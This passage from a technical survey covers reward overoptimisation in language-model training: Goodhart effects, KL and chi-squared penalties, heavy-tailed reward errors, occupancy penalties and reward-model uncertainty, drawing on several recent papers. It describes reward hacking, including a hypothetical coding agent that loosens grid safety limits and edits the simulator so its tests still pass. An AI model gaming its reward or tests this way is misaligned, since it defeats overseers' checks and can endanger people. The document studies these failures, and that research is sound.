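The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiment grew at first roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The other bound depends on the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only about 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data give no information about the rest, whose expected reward is still μ. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log N). The bound adds 1 inside the logarithm to cover the case in which no compared response is suitable.

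Suppose p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. Then 2pM is 6,000, and the data ceiling is √(2·log 6,001), or about 4.2 standard deviations. With 3 million comparisons the ceiling is about 4.7, so ten times as many labels raise it by only 12%. The KL budget at which the data become the limit rises from 8.7 to 11.0 nats. If the budget is only 4 nats, the gain is at most 2.8 standard deviations with either dataset.

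Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which achieves at least 1/√2 of the maximum for fixed p and very large budgets. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels do not change this limit, though they can require more data before the limit is a good approximation.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from up to 1,000 prompts, then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n, then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to these peaks. The line explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels were noiseless. It explained 95% to 96% when labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. Reweighting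 the sampled responses by exp(R̂/β) gave almost the same fits.

A linear fit in log M was nearly as good as one in √(log M), while linear fits in √M and M were much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(log M) explained 99.2%. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M and √(log M) are almost linear functions of each other, so the data support very slow growth more firmly than they support the square root.

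The experiment also differs from the theory in important ways. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. None of the responses to the new prompts had appeared in a comparison, whereas in the theory the policy can gain only by choosing compared responses. The number p is meant to represent how far data carry over between prompts, but the fitted lines do not estimate it. The gold scores for individual prompts were also visibly skewed, so the formula may work for reasons other than the normal distributions assumed in the proof.

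The theory does not explain the downturn either. Its proxy is the average reward of each response given the data, which is right on average for whichever response the policy picks, so loosening the KL limit can never reduce the expected intended reward. Extra optimisation eventually stops helping, and the curve flattens. It would fall only if the proxy scored responses too highly in the region that optimisation leads to.

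### Selection on noise

The winner's curse explains part of the gap between learned and intended reward. If R̂ = R + Z, where the noise Z is independent of R, both are normal and Z has mean zero, then the average intended reward of responses with a score of x is

E[R] + (x − E[R]) · Var(R) / ( Var(R) + Var(Z) ).

If R and Z have equal variance, the intended reward rises by half as much as the learned reward. Best-of-n at n = 1,000 then raises the learned reward by about 4.6 standard deviations of R and the intended reward by about 2.3. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

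The fraction in the formula is positive, so the intended reward always rises with the score. This kind of noise makes the learned reward overestimate the intended reward, but it cannot produce the fall in intended reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, can stop or reverse the gains.

Even normally distributed noise can make the intended reward fall if the noise is stronger for some responses than for others. Suppose that common responses have a mean reward of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and accurate scores. One response in a thousand is of an unfamiliar kind whose intended reward is always −1, and its score has noise with a standard deviation of 3. Under the policy proportional to π0·exp(R̂/β), the intended reward is 0.96 at β = 1, −0.11 at β = 0.67 and almost exactly −1 at β = 0.5. As β decreases,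 the policy shifts towards the unfamiliar responses because their scores vary most. Reward models are usually least certain where they have little data, so this case is more realistic than uniform noise.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart. The proxy learns a pattern that holds in the training data, such as longer answers being better, and the policy follows it beyond the point where it holds. They interpret the coefficient b as a measure of this effect, since b fell as proxies grew and presumably became more robust. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't separate the two effects.

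### The geometry of a wrong turn

The intended reward can also fall without any noise, in a small environment where every policy's return is known exactly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. A reward function assigns each point a height, which changes at a constant rate in any fixed direction.

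An optimiser that always moves in the direction that increases the learned reward fastest will move straight along R̂ while it is inside the solid. The intended reward also rises during this stage if the angle between R̂ and R is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the face, and the intended reward may fall in the new direction.

Three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, are enough to show how the intended reward can rise and then fall. Suppose their intended rewards are 0, 1 and 0.6, and their learned rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. The possible policies then form a triangle with one response at each corner.

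| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Learned reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0, 0.47, 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| End | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

At first the policy improves by choosing A less often, since both rewards rank A last. Once it stops choosing A, it can raise the learned reward only by replacing B with C. The same happens with the 1,000 responses. By β = 0.05 the mediocre responses make up only 0.3% of the policy's output, so nearly all further gains in score come from replacing good responses with the worthless one.

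Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur. They generated grids, trees and random environments, picked pairs of random rewards, treated one of each pair as the intended reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies for it. The intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Smaller angles between the rewards made a fall less likely. The percentage may be quite different for rewards that people or neural networks produce, rather than random ones.

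They also derive a rule for stopping in time. Let π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on be the policies along the path. If θ is the largest angle that R could make with R̂, the rule stops at policy πᵢ when

[ J(πᵢ₊₁,R̂) − J(πᵢ,R̂) ] / ‖μᵢ₊₁ − μᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖.

The left side is the gain in learned reward per unit of distance between occupancy measures. On the right, ‖R̂‖ is the length of R̂ after removing the part that does not affect how policies compare. Some reward within the angle θ would fall at the next step exactly when this inequality holds. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does for steepest ascent, the rule gives the policy on the path with the highest worst-case reward.

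In the example with three responses, ‖R̂‖ is 0.78. The gain per unit of distance is also 0.78 on the way to the edge but only 0.07 along it, so the rule stops at the edge for any θ above about 5.2 degrees. The real angle between the rewards is about 29 degrees. A developer who knew this would stop at the edge, with an intended reward of 0.79. A developer who assumed the angle was at most 5 degrees would continue to C.

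In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the intended reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible R could fall, even though most other rewards within the angle would still have risen.

The rule is also hard to apply to a language model. It requires occupancy measures, which would mean comparing probabilities over all possible responses, and an upper limit θ on the angle between the learned reward and the unknown intended reward R. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert evaluations. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy can perform as badly as it would without the rule.

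### Errors among the highest scores

Since optimisation concentrates on high scores, an error there costs more than the same error elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for intended rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy. They consider reward models that rearrange these values, so that the learned rewards are spread evenly too. The KL divergence then depends only on β and is the same for every arrangement. If g(u) is the intended reward of responses with a score of u, the policy's intended reward is

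∫ g(u)·exp(u/β) du / [ β·(exp(1/β) − 1) ],

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, an error at the top of the scale counts about 22,000 times as much as one at the bottom.

The table applies the formula to two reward models that are equally wrong on average. One reverses the ranking of the lower half of all responses, and the other reverses the ranking of the upper half.

| β | KL in nats | All correct | Lower half reversed | Upper half reversed |
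|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ranking errors within the lower half of responses soon stop mattering, but errors within the upper half make the intended reward rise and then fall. This happens even though both models still separate the better half from the worse half perfectly. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking only the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum at moderate KL.

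They describe the sensitive region as the one with high intended rewards, but the weight exp(u/β) depends on the learned score. In the 1,000-response example, the disastrous error is in the learned score of the response with the lowest intended reward. A reward model therefore has to avoid giving bad responses high scores, as well as score excellent ones highly.

Excellent responses are rare in the base policy's output, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. To keep the reward from picking up those models' style, they used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 identified how two strong responses differed and added new criteria to the rubric. A smaller model checked each response against the rubric during reinforcement learning.

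On medical prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined over four rounds using varied, high-quality responses. On finance prompts, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined much later.

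Accuracy on pairs of strong responses rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. This only partly supports the theory. Accuracy on weak responses also rose, from 66.2% to 69.8%, and refinement with four less varied pairs produced higher accuracy on strong responses (49.2%) but a lower medical win rate (31.4%). The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the policies, so that the labels and the judge would not disagree. Their win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences.

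### When capable optimisers cause catastrophe

In most of these experiments, overoptimisation produces bad summaries or low scores. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when it would cause a catastrophe. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, such as whether an energy grid keeps running, and an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises R̂. In their example, a power company's coding agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so the tests still pass.

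They define a catastrophe as any expected value below a threshold v that lies between two reference values. The first is the best value a policy can have if it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of human preferences. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but harmless. The second, which they expect to be far lower, is the value of fully optimising a reward function unrelated to what people want.

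Their main theorem gives the least information about R that R̂ must contain to keep the agent above v:

information ≥ (1/p_att) · KL(v‖u).

Here u is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward, and KL(v‖u) is the KL divergence between flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The number p_att measures how reliably an agent can bring about one particular outcome. For each outcome, we average the agent's highest possible chance of producing it over environments, and p_att is the largest of these averages.

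The factor 1/p_att arises because knowing that an outcome is safe helps only if the agent can reach it. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes to expect that the agent can reach one. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits, so R̂ must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about R, or 2.3 billion bits if p_att is one in a billion.

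Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so these numbers are large for human labelling. They are not impossible, because a reward model usually starts from a language model whose training text also contains information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues reach a more drastic conclusion because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But the theorem concerns the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is small unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, about 7 bits would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among everything a capable agent might bring about, which the theorem takes as given.

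The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about another, which rules out the generalisation that makes reward models useful. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell share a reward and different cells remain independent. It replaces the chance of reaching a single outcome with the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is reasonable for narrow cells, but a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a cell as broad as "the grid keeps running". With p_att close to 1, the bound in the example shrinks to 2.3 bits.

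A further condition is that people's preferences do not depend on what the environment makes attainable. This is doubtful, since the world people live in shapes many of their preferences. But the assumption is harder to dismiss for outcomes that no one has considered, which a very capable agent could reach.

The remaining conditions are that the agent pursues a fixed R̂ and finds the best policy in the whole environment. Developers usually stop training early or limit how far a policy can move, and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising anything when people use it. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it were, and what happens if an agent keeps learning about people's preferences while it acts. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from modern AI development is therefore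 too strong. The definitions cover such objectives, but the catastrophic conclusion requires all of these conditions.

A more encouraging theorem covers agents with limited optimisation. If some policies that look equally good in advance may turn out better than others, then there is a reward function with arbitrarily little information that, when optimised to a suitable strength, leads to better results than the best uninformed policy. The theorem guarantees only that such a reward function and strength exist, so a developer with a particular R̂ cannot use it to work out how far to optimise.

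## What staying close to the base policy guarantees

A developer who does not know how far to optimise R̂ can still limit how far the policy moves from π0, usually with a KL penalty. Under this penalty, a small error in R̂ can do much less harm than it does under plain maximisation.

### A loss proportional to the squared error

For a single prompt, let

J_β(π) = J(π,R) − β KL(π‖π0)

be the penalised objective with the intended reward. The policy π_R, proportional to π0·exp(R/β), maximises it. Training on R̂ instead gives a policy proportional to π0·exp(R̂/β), which is what π̂ means in this section. Putting the formula for π_R into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any policy π,

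J_β(π_R) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π_R).

The loss from training on R̂ is therefore β times the divergence between the two optimal policies. With Δ = R̂ − R, this equals

E_π̂[Δ] + β log E_π̂[exp(−Δ/β)].

When the errors are small compared with β, the logarithm is close to −E_π̂[Δ]/β. It cancels the first term, and only second-order terms remain. If R̂ never underrates a response, the inequalities log u ≤ u − 1 and e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 (for x ≥ 0) turn this into a bound:

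J_β(π_R) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[(R̂ − R)²] / (2β).

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on a bound of this form. If R̂ errs by at most ε in either direction, the loss is still at most ε²/(2β), because the loss depends only on how much Δ varies between responses. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0005, whereas the uniform bound for plain maximisation, 2ε, is 0.02.

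The average in the bound is taken over the trained policy's responses, not the base policy's. In the example with 1,000 responses, where R̂ gives a worthless response a score of 1, the mean squared error is 0.001 under the base policy. At β = 0.1 it is 0.023 under π̂, so the bound is 0.11, and the actual loss is 0.02. At β = 0.02 the mean squared error under π̂ is 0.6 and the bound is 15, which is useless because rewards lie between 0 and 1. A test on the base policy's responses would give an error of 0.001 in both cases.

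The bound also concerns the penalised objective, not the intended reward itself. For any comparison policy π, it implies

J(π,R) − J(π̂,R) ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + (loss in the penalised objective).

With π = π0 the KL term is zero, so π̂ can fall below the base policy by no more than the quadratic loss. The guarantee is weaker against better policies. A policy that spreads all probability over the 99 good responses has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy, which adds 0.23 to the bound at β = 0.1. A smaller β reduces the KL term but increases the quadratic loss. If the error is at most ε everywhere and the comparison policy is K nats from the base, the best choice is β = ε/√(2K), which makes the two terms add up to ε√(2K). This sum is again proportional to the error, and it is smaller than 2ε only when K is below 2.

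These results describe the exact optimum. In experiments, the KL penalty has often acted like early stopping. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every KL weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

### When no reward model in the class is right

Hong and colleagues study what guarantee still holds when the developer's class of reward models does not contain R. They measure this misspecification by ζ, the largest error that the best model in the class makes across all prompts and responses.

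Their algorithm works online. In each round it fits a reward function to all the numerical ratings so far, adds a bonus to every score, and draws a response from the policy proportional to π0·exp(R̂/β). The bonus covers both the uncertainty of the fit and ζ, so that with high probability R̂ never underrates a response, which is the condition the quadratic bound needs. After T rounds, the total loss in the penalised objective is at most of order

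(1/β) · [ d·log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ].

N is the number of reward functions in the class, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and d measures how many different responses the learner has to try before it can predict the rest. If d grows slowly, the average loss per round falls towards a value of order ζ²/β. With ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that value is 0.025, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't state. More data cannot reduce this value, but it is quadratic in the error ζ.

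The algorithm receives fresh ratings, centred on R, for its current policy's responses, a correction that a developer with a fixed set of comparisons doesn't get. The algorithm also requires the value of ζ, although the developer could run copies with different guesses and select among them. For tasks with H steps, the misspecification term becomes H³ζ²/β per episode, so it is a thousand times as large for ten steps as for one. Hong and colleagues add that their assumptions exclude heavy-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty alone may not be enough.

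### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, eᵗˣ·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit gives no protection when the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. They show (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

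Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² under the base policy, for every t ≥ 1. Rewards above t then average 2t. The table shows three ways to raise the overall mean by about 20.

| Outcomes made more likely | Base probability | New probability | KL in nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.082 | 100 |
| Above 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 100 |
| Above 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000002 | 100 |

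As the threshold rises, the policy has to produce the extreme outcomes less often, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the chi-squared divergence stays at 100.

Another theorem extends the result to policies that write text token by token. If R is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence also keeps the average of R close to its value under the base policy. The policy can therefore have an enormous learned reward without any real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them.

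Their Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. Let R̂ = R + X, where the error X is independent of R, R and X are light-tailed, R has no upper limit and R̂ has a continuous distribution. Then the intended reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The tails must also be light enough for an optimal policy to exist at every β, as normal tails are. The weight exp(R̂/β) splits into exp(R/β)·exp(X/β), so with independence the distribution of R shifts exactly as it would without error, and the error's only harm is that it adds to the KL divergence. If R is normal with a standard deviation of 1, for example, its average rises by 1/β.

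Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. The weaker condition that the error averages zero at every value of R is not enough. In their counterexample, R is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when R lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Among responses whose learned reward exceeds a rising threshold, the average of R approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but very high learned rewards come mostly from responses with R just below 1.) They suggest that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the intended reward fall.

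They then tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy, which is very little reward for so large a divergence. This suggests that the errors of these two models are light-tailed too, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

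A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If R̂ lies between 0 and 1, a policy at a KL divergence of K from the base policy can raise its average by at most √(K/2), so a tiny divergence allows only a tiny gain. But ordinary overoptimisation remains possible, as in the 1,000-response example, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. Clipping rewards to bound them can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

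Another option is to replace the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergences, a family that approaches KL at order 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the rise in learned reward, if the probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as t⁻². (When the learned reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its rise to σ√χ² whatever the shape of the tail.)

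The experiments raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which made them heavy-tailed but kept their order. With a KL penalty, the gold score no longer rose steadily with the proxy score, but higher-order penalties made the relationship steadier. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment tests the penalties but gives little evidence of how common such tails are. The theorem also limits only the inflation of R̂, which does not ensure that R improves.

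### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee about R itself. They call R̂ an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with R is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let σ_R and σ_R̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over those visits. Their Theorem 5.1 states that for any policy π that visits only states and actions the base policy can also visit,

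[ J(π,R) − J(π0,R) ] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · ( [ J(π,R̂) − J(π0,R̂) ] / σ_R̂ − √( (1−r²)·χ²(μ_π‖μ_π0) ) ).

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and subtracts r times the rescaled R from the rescaled R̂. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ_π0 to μ_π changes the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

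Suppose optimisation raises the learned reward by 1.9 standard deviations and χ² is 4. At r = 0.9, the subtracted term is √(0.19 × 4), or 0.87, so R must have risen by at least (1.9 − 0.87)/0.9, or 1.14 standard deviations. At r = 0.5, the subtracted term is 1.73 and the guaranteed gain is 0.34 standard deviations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this by finding the worst reward function with correlation r. With g for the normalised gain in learned reward, the guaranteed gain becomes

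r·g − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − g²),

which is 1.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.41 at r = 0.5 for the same policy. Of the policy's total movement of 4, raising the learned reward accounts for 1.9², or 3.61, and only the remaining 0.39 can do unrelated damage. Both bounds become positive at the same point, when g exceeds √((1−r²)·χ²), so the sharper one certifies larger improvements but not more policies.

The theorem suggests maximising

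J(π,R̂) − λ·√χ²(μ_π‖μ_π0), with λ = σ_R̂·√(1−r²).

Zhang and colleagues show that, in the one-step case, the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty assigns each response a probability proportional to π0·(R̂ − t) if its score R̂ exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. Above the threshold, probabilities therefore grow linearly with the score rather than exponentially.

In the 1,000-response example, the chi-squared policy with a threshold of 0.5 never gives the mediocre responses. It gives the worthless response 1.2% of the time and earns an intended reward of 0.89. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the policy is almost the same distance from the base (2.4 nats instead of 2.3), but it gives the worthless response 6.9% of the time and earns 0.84. The correlation r is 0.97 in this example and the chi-squared policy has a χ² of 9, so Theorem 5.1 guarantees that policy an intended reward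 of at least 0.82. The sharper bound gives exactly 0.89. The chi-squared policy can still fail, since raising the threshold to 0.899 makes the worthless response as likely as the 99 good ones together.

### Penalising actions or occupancy

Penalties on action probabilities and on occupancy measures are identical for a single prompt, but they can differ greatly over many steps, because small changes in each action can add up to a large change in which states the policy visits.

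Suppose a machine runs until an operator's mistake breaks it for good. The chance of a mistake at each step is 0.01% under the base policy and 1% under the optimised policy. With γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time the machine is broken rises from 1% to 50%. But the KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.036 nats at each step while the machine runs, and zero afterwards. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 25, so a penalty on occupancy would reflect the increase in broken time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a general guarantee like Theorem 5.1 is impossible for almost every penalty on action probabilities.

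They found the same effect in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses. The intended reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, using the best strength for each penalty. The first two columns are in thousands.

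| Training | Glucose control | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, action χ² | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, state-action KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | – |
| Proxy, state-action χ² | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | – |
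| Intended reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | – |

In glucose control, penalising divergence from the base policy's actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Penalising divergence from its occupancy achieved most of the improvement that training on the intended reward did. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less there than the choice between actions and occupancy. In the traffic task, action penalties already worked well. In the pandemic task, where the policy sets lockdown rules, even occupancy penalties gained little compared with what was possible.

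For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty gave a reward 0.13 higher than KL, but this is weak evidence that it works better, because the standard deviation across KL runs was 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the intended reward, which developers cannot do outside an experiment.

### The price of the guarantee

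Theorem 5.1 requires r, the correlation between R̂ and the true reward, which nobody can compute because the true reward is unobserved. Estimating r from ratings of the base policy's responses can fail. In the 1,000-response example, a sample of 500 responses omits the worthless response 61% of the time. R̂ is then perfect on the sample, so the estimated r is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, but calculating that return also requires assuming a value of r.

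Developers also have to estimate the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the policy's states and actions from those of the base policy, and its output estimates the log density ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated this network too rarely, so its estimates were poor, and the policies visited states and actions that the base policy never visited. There the true ratio is infinite and Theorem 5.1 does not apply. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

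Even a perfect estimate does not help if good behaviour is far from the base policy. Suppose a hacking policy gains 5 in learned reward at a divergence of 4, and the intended policy gains 3 at a divergence of 3. The intended policy beats the base only if the penalty weight is below 1, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 2, so no weight makes it the best of the three. More generally, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) note in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that keeping a policy near a trusted reference often reduces performance, because it can block legitimate improvement as well as hacking.

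One proposed method needs no base policy. When the agent meets an experience whose reward it did not predict, the algorithm simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of return, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. But the method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and if the estimate of return is off by up to ε, each accepted experience can still lower the true return by up to 2ε.

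### Agents that act over many steps

For an agent that only writes text, the next state is the transcript so far plus the new token, so a whole trajectory can be treated as one long response. The quadratic bound then applies to the error in its total reward. If R̂ overrates each of ten steps by 0.1, the total error is 1 and its square is 1, compared with a squared error of 0.01 for a single step. Tools and users add randomness that the policy does not control, so trajectories that involve them can't be treated as one response.

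Limits on each token also add up. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that when the KL divergence per token is capped, the divergence of a whole turn is at most the cap times the turn's maximum length. With a cap of 0.01 nats and turns of up to 2,000 tokens, this bound is 20 nats. A divergence of 20 nats is enough for a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million attempts. The reference in that paper is the previous version of the policy, so the distance from π0 can keep growing with each update.

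An occupancy penalty would address this in principle, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend one for agents that hold conversations or use tools. But it is hard to apply to text. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that density ratios over text states are hard to estimate, and that the variance of weights for whole trajectories grows exponentially with their length. If the state is the full transcript, almost no state occurs twice. A coarser state description would make estimation easier but could leave out what went wrong.

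Policies trained on whole conversations still need such limits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy talked with a simulated user and was rewarded with the average score of its replies. It exploited some of the same faults in the reward model as in single-turn training, such as a preference for replies that ask several questions at once.

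A more basic problem is that π0 is usually only an imitation of the people whose behaviour developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. If people never take a harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%, the imitator can still score very well on its training measure, KL(people‖imitator). For a policy that copies the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

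The main theorem in "RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some new kind of event occurs and then maximise the agent's reward. No data from before the event contradicts this hypothesis, so its weight depends on how many extra bits the program needs to describe the event, the reward and the target value. After the event, an agent can follow a nearly optimal policy for R̂ while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays within about that many bits, however long it goes on acting. If the description takes 30 bits, the divergence is about 21 nats, which is within the total allowance after 2,100 tokens at 0.01 nats per token.

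More training data helps very slowly, because new and simple events keep occurring. Real language models only approximate this ideal, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. When they fine-tuned the language model Mixtral with a KL penalty, the policy exploited the probability that the base model still assigns to simple behaviours. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain instead of spreading probability over actions people might take. In theory this avoids the problem, but computing such an imitator exactly is infeasible, and they had no practical approximation to test.

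## Measuring a reward model's uncertainty

A KL penalty treats a shift towards responses that R̂ scores reliably the same as a shift towards responses unlike any in R̂'s training data. An error bar on each score would let developers treat the two differently. Several methods produce error bars, but these error bars measure different things, and all of them can be narrow where R̂ is badly wrong.

### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

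Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 50% chance of winning in each of two comparisons. In one comparison, 1,000 annotators have already judged the two responses and split evenly. In the other, nobody has compared anything similar, and the developer knows only that the two responses' rewards differ by 3, not which is higher. The first response's true chance of winning that comparison is either 95% or 5%, which average to 50%.

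The even split is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the labels and remains however much data the developer collects. The other case is mostly epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data. *RewardUQ* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula. Let Y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, and let p be its unknown winning probability. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[ p(1−p) ],

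where the first term on the right is epistemic and the second aleatoric.

| | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
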